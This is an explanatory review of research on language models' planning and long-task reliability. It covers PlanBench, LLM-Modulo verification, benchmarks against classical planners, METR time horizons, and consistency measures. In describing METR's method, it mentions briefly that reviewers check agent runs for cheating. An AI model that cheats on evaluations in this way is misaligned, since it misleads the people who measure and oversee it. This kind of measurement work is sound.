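*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) uses a validator to test language models on two standard kinds of planning problem, Blocksworld (stacking blocks) and Logistics (moving packages between places). It has about 26,000 prompts of eight types, including making a plan, finding an optimal plan, judging a given plan and replanning after an unexpected change. Some versions replace the names of actions and objects with misleading words or random strings.

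In one example, GPT-4 had to put an orange block on a red one. Its plan took six steps instead of four because it also moved the red block off a blue one, which was unnecessary. The validator accepted the plan because the task only required one that worked.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) reported in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. Claude 3 Opus, the best model in their comparison, solved 59.3% of 600 Blocksworld problems without seeing a worked example, but it solved none when the actions and objects had misleading names. A conventional planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions, does equally well whatever the names are. Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that the models were probably recalling plans for similar problems.

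They also doubted that a language model could be reasoning in any principled way, because it does the same amount of computation for each token it writes, however hard the question is. They thought other researchers had been more impressed because models have a lot of knowledge about what goes into, say, a wedding, and people who never have to carry out a wedding plan can easily mistake a good outline for a plan that works. The difficult part is fitting the steps together so that none undoes what another needs.

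In their proposed framework, LLM-Modulo, the model reads the problem and writes a plan. External programs called critics, including a sound verifier, test the plan and report any problems. If the plan fails, the model tries again. Any plan that passes is correct for the problem as stated, but the model may never produce one that does.

Someone also has to write the critics. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest having a model draft the description of the actions and their effects, which people then correct. The system could then make plans without human review of each one. Reviewing one description is much less work than reviewing every plan if the company makes thousands of deliveries.

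OpenAI's first reasoning models, released in September 2024, weakened the claim that models can't plan. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that an o1 model solved 247 of 600 disguised Blocksworld problems, which earlier models had almost always failed. The o1 model took an average of 82 seconds per problem, while a conventional planner solved all 600 in about a quarter of a second each.

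*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) found that adding an external verifier further improved the o1 models' results and guaranteed that any plan the verifier accepted was correct. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, o1-preview solved 10–12% of problems alone and about 43% in an LLM-Modulo system.

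### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gave new reasons to doubt that models can make long plans that work. It tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty the researchers could raise gradually. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven disks and 1,023 for ten.

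Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary models given the same computing budget. The ordinary models did better on simple puzzles, and the reasoning models on harder ones. Past a certain difficulty, both failed no matter how much computation they used.

In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat. One reply, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), notes that some of the versions tested had no solution. Failing to solve those isn't evidence that a model can't plan, although a good answer would have said they were impossible.

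That objection doesn't weaken the Tower of Hanoi results, but a test of a newer model does. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, found that GPT-5-mini solved 73% of a set of puzzles of increasing size without help. The Tower of Hanoi is also an odd test of planning, because one short procedure solves it at any size. The hard part is writing out hundreds of moves without a mistake, and a model can fail at that even if it has the right procedure.

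### Language models against conventional planners

The best evidence that models can now plan comes from Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp's *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), which they revised in May 2026 to include newer models. They generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The new Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, and some plans run to more than 1,000 steps. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps.

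Each model received the formal description of a problem, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common pitfalls. It had one attempt and no tools. The competing planners had 30 minutes per problem on a single processor core. A problem counted as solved only if VAL accepted the plan, which could be any length.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 problems. Scorpion Maidu, the best of the three conventional planners, solved 234.

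| Domain (45 problems each) | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (restacking blocks) | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches, with allergies) | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (planetary rovers collecting data) | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
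| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

GPT-3.5 solved none of these problems and GPT-4.1 solved 20. GPT-5 solved 205, including one with a valid plan of 1,729 steps.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the planners comes from two domains, Childsnack and Spanner, where the same patterns of action recur. Over the other six domains, the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 181 problems and Gemini 156. The planners also have different strengths, so running all three and keeping any plan found would have solved at least 253 problems. Doing the same with all the language models would have solved at least 247. The planners also need far less computing power, typically taking seconds on one processor core, whereas the models need clusters of specialised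 chips.

Still, a general-purpose language model that can compete with specialised planners at all is remarkable, and the scrambled problems make it harder to attribute this to memory. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems. Its reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the domains anyway, for example by identifying Sokoban from the structure of the grid. But its total fell by seven both in those four domains and in the four it never recognised, so recognition doesn't seem to explain its success. Other models relied more on names. GPT-5's total fell from 205 to 152, and DeepSeek-R1's from 157 to 93.

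These results undermine much of the 2024 argument. A reasoning model can spend more computation on a hard problem by writing more tokens, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially more when the names were scrambled. But the practical advice in LLM-Modulo still holds, because Corrêa and colleagues followed part of it by putting every plan through a sound verifier and discarding the ones that failed. The 245 successes show that the model can plan, but it had no valid plan for the other 115 problems, nearly a third, so the results don't show that its plans are safe to carry out unchecked.

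### Wrong plans and missing answers

Those 115 failures would be more dangerous in practice if the model returned a faulty plan than if it returned none. When a conventional planner fails, it runs out of time or memory and returns nothing, so its user knows there is no plan. A language model can also return nothing, but it may instead return a plan that looks complete and doesn't work. Corrêa and colleagues do not report how many failures were of each kind.

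*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) reports a test of two GPT-4o models and two Gemini 2.0 models, all older models without reasoning training. They were given 40 solvable planning problems in ordinary English, using six prompting methods. The plan validator VAL checked their answers against a hidden formal version of each problem. The best combination, GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning, solved 31 of the 40.

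Across all the combinations, 595 of 960 answers failed. About 89% of the failures were plans containing an illegal action, and most of the rest were legal plans that did not reach the goal. About 2% were answers that the software could not read as a plan. The models wrongly declared a solvable problem impossible only once in 1,440 attempts, a total that includes a further 480 in which they acted step by step.

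The models gave up nearly as rarely when a problem had no solution. The researchers made ten problems impossible, for example by removing the only truck in the city where a package had to go. The models identified these problems as impossible in 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%). Reasoning models may do better, but Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite an earlier test in which o1-preview identified only 27% of impossible Blocksworld problems.

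In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), Qwen3-4B, a small model running without extended reasoning, was given the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks. Its first 22 moves were correct, but the 23rd put a large disk on a smaller one. It then wrote another 40 lines, ending with a statement that all the disks had reached the last peg. The puzzle needs at least 127 moves, so the answer was too short to be correct. Errors often come much earlier. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025) found that 58.3% of invalid plans broke a rule at the first action.

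A larger share of newer models' failures are probably blank answers, because long reasoning can use up the token limit. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens on the scrambled problems. Newer models also seem to write fewer invalid plans. In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026), models planned sequences of software actions and had one chance to repair any plan that failed validation. The plan was still invalid in 23% of turns with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, and in 4% with GPT-5 mini.

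A 4% failure rate would be manageable if a validator caught the bad plans, since the system could try again or call a person. Without a validator, one plan in 25 would fail partway through. Some valid plans were also worse than those from a conventional search, because they included unnecessary steps or took steps in an unhelpful order.

### Long corridors and wrong descriptions

SokoBench uses a very simple version of Sokoban. The player stands at one end of a corridor, the goal is at the other, and a single box lies between them. The player has to walk to the box and keep pushing, so the only difficulty is making the right number of moves. Monti and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and the open model GPT-oss 120B on corridors of 5 to 100 squares.

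Accuracy fell steadily once the solution needed more than about 25 moves. The models miscounted the squares, and in long corridors they often repeated the same step in their reasoning until they ran out of tokens. Monti and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on how far ahead models can plan.

Later results make it unlikely that this limit is fundamental to language models. When La Malfa and colleagues retested corridors of 90 to 100 squares, GPT-5 solved 34% and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model, solved 78%. Monti and colleagues suspected that the way they drew the map affected the results. A vertical corridor is drawn as a long series of line breaks, and models did worse on vertical corridors even with a planner's help.

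Monti and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini describe each puzzle in PDDL, a formal language, and pass the description to a conventional planner. This helped only modestly. The model made just seven errors in the language itself across 320 runs. More often, it wrote valid PDDL that described the wrong puzzle, so the planner's solution did not push the box all the way. A validator using the same description would have accepted that plan. To catch the error, someone would have to compare the description with the original map.

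### Pairing a model with a planner

La Malfa and colleagues built a more elaborate system of this kind. A model turns a request in ordinary language into PDDL, and a conventional planner looks for a plan. Further model calls use the error messages from the planner and validator to repair the PDDL, up to four times. A final call translates the plan back into ordinary language.

They tested it on four sets of PlanBench problems and three kinds of scheduling problem from Google's Natural Plan benchmark. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

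| Problems | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Logistics | 49.3 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Disguised Logistics | 7.3 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 97.3 |
| Finding a meeting time | 82.9 | 85.3 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| Meeting friends across a city | 85.3 | 81.3 | 84.4 | 84.0 |
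| Planning a trip | 5.3 | 3.3 | 98.4 | 98.0 |

The planner greatly improved GPT-5.4's results on the PlanBench problems but barely improved Gemini 3 Flash's, which had little room to improve. On the long Sokoban corridors, Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate fell from 78% to 20% when it had to use the planner.

Some of GPT-5.4's scores seem implausibly low, though. It solved 7.3% of the disguised Logistics problems, while the older GPT-5 solved 21 of 45 scrambled delivery problems in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues. The marking may be part of the reason. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini compare each plan with a reference answer, but many planning problems have several valid solutions. GPT-5-mini may reject a plan that differs from the reference even if it works and a validator would accept it.

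The marking was also unstable. When GPT-5-mini graded the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the success rate varied by 6.8 points on average, and by 12 points on one set. La Malfa and colleagues warn that a judge may be unable to recognise a correct solution to a problem it couldn't solve itself. Some reference answers were also doubtful. The trip problems counted a day of travel as a day in both cities, while the GPT-5 models counted it only in the city the traveller was leaving. GPT-5.4's score of 5.3% may therefore reflect this disagreement more than its ability to plan a trip.

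### Rotas, timetables and other everyday plans

Most office planning has no PDDL description, so researchers who want realistic problems have to accept a weaker check. *PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has 467 problems based on real work such as shift rotas, hiring plans, power supply and emergency response. Each problem has a checklist of requirements, and GPT-oss-120b, a weaker model than the best ones tested, judges whether a plan meets them.

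At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 met 92.4% of the requirements on average but produced a plan that met all of them for only 63.2% of the problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for 53.3%. Plans were less likely to meet every requirement as the number of requirements grew, and GPT-5.4's success rate fell to 40.0% on problems with 15 or more.

About two-thirds of GPT-5.4's failures, excluding blank answers and refusals, came from a wrong calculation or assignment, such as giving a job to someone who was not available. Overlooked requirements caused 15%, and losing track of how earlier steps had changed the situation caused 11%. Only 3% were formatting errors. Most of these failed plans were therefore largely right, which makes them harder to catch by eye, but a rota that meets 14 of its 15 requirements can still leave a hospital ward with no nurse on Sunday night.

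A company could program many of these checks without a full formal model. A few lines of code can confirm that every shift is staffed and that nobody works two shifts at once. Requirements such as "share the unpopular shifts fairly" are harder to check, because someone has to decide what counts as fair before a program can test it.

### What the tests leave out

Even the realistic problems contain all the information the model needs, while real requests often leave some out. If a manager asks for the kettle to arrive "as soon as possible", the model has to guess whether that justifies delaying six other deliveries. A validator can't settle this, because it checks the plan against the written goal. The trip problems show that even the length of a stay can be ambiguous.

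Most of these tests also assume that nothing changes unless the plan changes it. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues note that their own problems are about as benign as planning problems get, since the planner has full information, actions have predictable results and nobody else interferes. In practice, roads close and customers go out. A 200-step plan that was valid in the morning may fail at the third step by the afternoon, so the model also needs to detect the change and make a new plan.

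Mistakes have no consequences in most of the tests, because the validator finds an illegal action before anyone takes it. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also ran a version in which models acted one step at a time and a single illegal action ended the attempt. In GPT-4o's best result, the number of problems solved fell from 31 of 40 to 16. The models could have written a full plan first and then followed it, so the new conditions did not make the problems harder. The models could also check the current state at any point, and their instructions advised them to do so when unsure, but they checked before only 7.3% of their actions.

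The researchers then had a second call to the same model review each action before it took effect. Illegal actions still ended 66% of attempts, compared with 67% without the reviewer. A validator in the same position would have stopped every illegal action.

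## How does the chance of failure grow with the length of a task?

The length of a task matters more when later steps depend on earlier ones. A plan of 200 steps fails if a single step is illegal. But when a model sorts complaint letters, misfiling one doesn't affect the others. A model that misfiles 1% of letters gets about 10 wrong in a batch of 1,000 and about 100 wrong in a batch of 10,000, so the share it gets right stays at 99%.

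Suppose the company asks an agent to build software that sorts its letters. The job takes 100 steps, and any mistake left uncorrected ruins the result. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of getting all 100 right is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37%. For a job of 1,000 steps, the chance is about 1 in 23,000.

If a check catches nine in ten mistakes in time for the agent to fix them, only 0.1% of steps stay wrong, and the chance of finishing all 100 steps correctly rises to about 90%.

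The timing of the check also makes a large difference. If a sound verifier tests only the finished software, the agent has to start again after every failure and takes an average of 273 steps to produce one good result. If the verifier tests each step as the agent takes it, the agent repeats only the failed steps, and the average is 101. For the 1,000-step job, the averages are about 23 million and 1,010.

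### Mistakes that spread

An agent can recover from some mistakes. When a program crashes, the agent can read the error message and fix the fault, so it may still finish the job after many mistakes. Other mistakes do more damage than the arithmetic accounts for. If the agent wrongly decides at step 3 that the dates on the letters put the month first, it can carry out the remaining 97 steps perfectly and still deliver software that misdates half the letters. Because the program doesn't crash, the agent has no error message to prompt it to go back.

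In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues measured how mistakes build up when a model needs neither knowledge nor a plan. They gave each model a table that paired words with numbers. On every turn, the model had to look up some words and add their numbers to a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than small models did, even when the small models were almost perfect on a single turn.

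Accuracy on each step also fell as the run went on, only partly because the text grew longer. When the researchers planted wrong answers in earlier turns, the models made more new mistakes. Larger models were no less prone to this, but reasoning models mostly avoided it. GPT-5 carried out more than 1,000 steps in a single reply.

Sinha and colleagues also argue that short tests understate progress. If mistakes are independent and never corrected, the chance of success falls to one half after ln 0.5 ÷ ln p steps, where p is the accuracy on each step. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point on a short test can therefore let a model handle tasks ten times as long.

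### A million steps without a mistake

One way to stop mistakes from spreading is to hide the earlier working from each step. Meyerson and colleagues did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025). Their system, MAKER, used a small model without reasoning training to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. A separate call to the model chose each move, given only the current position, the previous move and the procedure to follow.

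Several calls to the model voted on each move until one option led by a set margin. Ordinary software discarded answers that were badly formatted or unusually long, because these were often wrong.

Voting is so effective here because a wrong option rarely gets far enough ahead to win. Suppose a model gets one move in 500 wrong, always in the same way, and an option needs a three-vote lead to win. Without voting, the model would make about 2,100 mistakes in the whole puzzle. With voting, the chance that the wrong option gets three votes ahead before the right one does is about (1/499)³, or 1 in 124 million, for each move. The chance of even one wrong move in the whole puzzle is then below 1%.

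Voting corrects mistakes only if they are random. If a model misunderstands a step, most of its votes will be for the same wrong answer, and more voting will only confirm it. The researchers also supplied the procedure, so every move had one right answer that was easy to find. Some office work is similar, such as copying figures between systems, but designing the letter-sorting software is not. Someone would first have to divide that job into small steps, and a mistake there would affect all the work that followed.

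### How METR measures the length of a task

Most tasks have no natural number of steps, so researchers need another measure of length. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, measures a task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, that it completes at a given success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed. METR estimates the length when it has no reliable times. An AI agent with tools then makes six separate attempts at each task, and software scores the results. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

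METR then fits a curve to each agent's results. It can be written as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ),

where t is the length of the task in human time and b sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent works on it. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than a person would. A large batch of small jobs also doesn't count as one long task. METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, and by the same rule sorting 10,000 letters is a very short task repeated 10,000 times.

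In March 2025 the best model's horizon was about an hour. In METR's update of November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the horizons of public models at up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months.

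### How firm are the figures?

The growth in models' time horizons is better established than any single model's horizon. When METR revised its set of tasks early in 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The revised set had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those 31. Claude Opus 4.5's estimated horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes, with a confidence interval from just under 3 hours to just over 12. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, and its November update added longer tasks.

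The fitted curve can also give odd results when there are few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its estimated 50% horizon was 59 minutes. It failed every task lasting two to four hours, which lowered the fitted curve.

The human times are uncertain too. METR averages only successful attempts, which leaves out people who gave up. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with that and other uncertainties included. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version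 of the analysis. METR may also have used stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

A tenfold increase in length adds more difficulty at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty for the models hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. For the same reason, a company may gain little reliability by cutting half-hour tasks into pieces of a few minutes.

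### From half the time to nearly every time

Few people would leave an agent unsupervised if it failed half the time, so the horizons at higher success rates matter more. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate them. He found that METR's early results fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute a person would need to do the task. We would expect this if a task consisted of many steps and failure at any one of them could end the attempt.

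The chance of success then falls exponentially with the length of the task, and the agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes 50% of 27-hour tasks completes 25% of 54-hour tasks. The same agent completes 80% of tasks that take about 8.7 hours and 99% of tasks that take about 23 minutes.

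METR's 80% horizons are shorter than this model predicts. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes them for o3 and GPT-5. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives an 80% horizon of 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, whose 50% horizon was about 16 hours.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the failure rate is constant | 80% horizon from METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min |
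| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 h | about 5 h | 4 h |

The comparison suggests that agents fail more often on short tasks than they would at a constant failure rate, though it isn't a clean test because METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve. If the ratios in the table still hold, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 5 to 7 hours.

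In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate after Gus Hamilton fitted a more general curve, the Weibull distribution. It gives the chance of success on a task of length t as exp(−(t ÷ λ)ᵏ), where λ sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found that k clustered around 0.6 for AI models and was significantly below 1 for every one. For people, k was about 0.37, so people with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

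The choice of curve makes little difference at 80% success but a very large difference at 99%. The table applies three curves to a model with a 50% success horizon of 27 hours. The logistic curve, the type METR uses, has a steepness calculated from GPT-5's two horizons.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes |
| Logistic, as steep as GPT-5's | 4.9 hours | 6 minutes |
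| Weibull with k = 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes |

Hamilton's own fits differ even more. Ord gives an example in which the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the logistic estimate. The logistic curve fits slightly better, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, and there isn't enough evidence in the data to choose between them. He calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

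METR does not report the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time. Measuring it would take many more tasks, including very short ones, for which human times are hard to measure reliably. A few broken tasks could also spoil the result. If 1% of the tasks were impossible because of a scoring fault, even a perfect agent could score no higher than 99%.

METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. If it also doubled every 3.6 months, and the current pace held throughout, it would reach 27 hours in about two to three years, depending on which of the three curves is right.

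### Tasks a model always fails

A 50% success rate might mean that an agent has an even chance on each task, or that it always completes half the tasks and never completes the others. METR reports that GPT-5 was in between. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Chance alone would not produce this pattern. If GPT-5 had an independent 50% chance of success on every attempt, it would succeed on all six at only one task in 64. So whether it succeeds depends heavily on the particular task, even among tasks of similar length.

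This may also explain why the failure rate seems to fall. As tasks get longer, the ones a model still completes are increasingly the kinds it is good at, so adding more length reduces its success rate less. If so, the falling rate doesn't mean an agent becomes more careful as it works.

Trying again can help with tasks that the model sometimes completes, but not with the third of tasks where all six attempts fail. Those tasks need a better model, more information or a person.

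### The case against the chart

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, many people took the result as a sign that AI was close to replacing software engineers. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar, that reliability is the main weakness of these systems, and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. METR concedes the last point when it explains why it has no 99% figure. It reasonably expects a similar trend at that level, but if task length grows at a similar rate from only a few minutes, such a system still can't do a day's work dependably.

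Marcus also suspects that much of the recent improvement came from tools such as code interpreters and verification, and less from the models themselves. METR's agents can run their code, so a horizon of 27 hours measures what a model can do with an external check available.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* mainly criticises the tasks. METR's original paper listed several ways in which its tasks differ from real work, and Witkin thinks these differences make the results nearly meaningless. Software must be able to score every task, so few call for judgement. No task involves working with or against anyone else, and mistakes carry a penalty in few of them. Witkin adds that no model in METR's results had scored above 30% on the messiest half of the tasks. He also says the group of people METR timed was small and biased.

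An agent can make many mistakes and still finish a task if it can try again without penalty. If its actions can't be undone, its chance of finishing without harm will be closer to the product of its chances of success at each step. For 100 steps with a 99% chance of success each, that is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

METR accepts most of the objections about realism. It says that its tasks are cleaner than real work, that agents did worse on the messier ones, and that success drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring. It also warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do a professional's daily work, because its tasks suit someone who is new to a project and has no background knowledge. Still, models that once failed hour-long programming tasks now complete much longer ones, and no plausible error in the human completion times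 would remove that trend, so Witkin goes too far in saying that the chart shows almost nothing.

METR's update also covered work that software can't score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and no model met the standard the group sets for its employees.

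### Hours on the chart, minutes at work

Ramez Naam bases his objection on the AI companies' own figures. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes in Google's internal work and about 16 minutes in OpenAI's. The OpenAI figure already includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He estimates that the same systems' METR-style horizons would be 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

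Part of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to the code, while an expert on a project may be up to ten times faster. A job that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might therefore take one of METR's contractors more than two and a half hours. Even the full factor of ten would leave a gap of three to four times, which messier work could account for. The benchmark figure is also an estimate, which Naam derived from a general index of model ability.

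OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gives a more favourable impression. Between March and October, the estimated share of two- to four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four- to eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%.

Naam's 16 minutes and OpenAI's 46% are compatible because success falls gradually with length. An agent can complete nearly half of the tasks that take a researcher just under three hours and still fail one in five of those that take about a quarter of an hour. With a constant failure rate, doubling the length would have cut October's 46% to 21%, but the actual figure was 35%. A Weibull curve with k at 0.6 gives 31%. The same curve, drawn through 46% at just under three hours, reaches 80% at about 21 minutes, close to Naam's figure.

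For the same reason, we learn very little from a statement that agents "can" do tasks of a certain length. In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That may well be true of some tasks of that length, even though OpenAI's agents failed about two-thirds of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October.

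The kind of work mattered at least as much as the length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 35% that involved starting the training, and 25% that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person substantial effort to correct. At October's success rate, about 54 of every 100 two-to-four-hour tasks would fail, and some of those may look finished.

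## Do models give the same result twice, and do they know when they are wrong?

Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of completing a task on each try. In five independent tries, it will almost certainly succeed at least once, because the chance of failing all five is 1 in 100,000. But its chance of succeeding all five times is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%. Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k tries pass@k, and the chance of succeeding in all k tries pass^k.

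Pass@k is the right measure when a check can identify a successful attempt, as a validator does with plans. Without such a check, pass^k, which requires all k attempts to succeed, matters more. If five customers make the same refund request, all five should get the right answer. For this reason, Pan and colleagues want developers to report pass^k. The gap between the two measures also shows how much success depends on chance. An agent that always completes the same nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth scores 90% on both, because its results don't vary between attempts.

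### Fifteen models, five runs each

Rabanser and colleagues measured this on two sets of tasks, with models ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. GAIA has 165 open-ended tasks that require browsing the web, handling files and combining several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a customer and changes bookings in a database. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks, because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24.

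Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the models' randomness to zero where they could, but small differences in how servers do the calculations can still change the output. They then repeated the tasks with the instructions reworded in five ways, with tools that had a 20% chance of failing, and with changes to details such as date formats. After finishing a task, each agent rated its confidence that it had succeeded.

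To score consistency on a task, the researchers take the share of runs that succeeded, p, and calculate (2p − 1)². An agent scores 1 if it succeeds on all five runs or fails on all five, 0.36 if it succeeds on four, and 0.04 if it succeeds on three. To score robustness, they divide accuracy under the changed conditions by normal accuracy. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the quality of the confidence ratings. They report safety separately because a rare disaster could go unnoticed in an average.

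Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that completed a task on one run often failed it on another. They tended to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used varied widely between runs.

Most models coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but rewording the instructions still changed the outcomes. The size of this effect varied a lot between models, and the latest ones generally showed only modest improvement. Rabanser and colleagues find it odd that agents handle real technical faults better than paraphrased instructions. One possible reason is that a failed tool usually returns an error message, while an agent that misreads an instruction gets no sign that anything is wrong.

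The consistency formula may explain part of the slow progress. If an old model fails a task on all five runs and its successor succeeds on two, the consistency score for that task falls from 1 to 0.04, even though the new model is more capable. This may also be why small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, a result Rabanser and colleagues attribute to the greater variety of solutions that large models can find. The inconsistency still matters, because a user of the new model can't tell which runs will succeed.

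The study has other limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. It covers two benchmarks, with one agent program for each, and used a language model to judge whether agents had broken safety rules. It set randomness to zero, which may make agents look more consistent than they are in use. The τ-bench results cover only 26 tasks, so they could partly reflect chance. The newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, were released too late to be included.

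### Will better models make this unnecessary?

While models still make mistakes, accuracy alone can't distinguish a steady model, whose users can learn which tasks to avoid, from an erratic one. Some people object that reliability needs no separate measurement because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. A model that is always right is consistent, and it can truthfully claim complete confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect models, but reply that current ones are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve.

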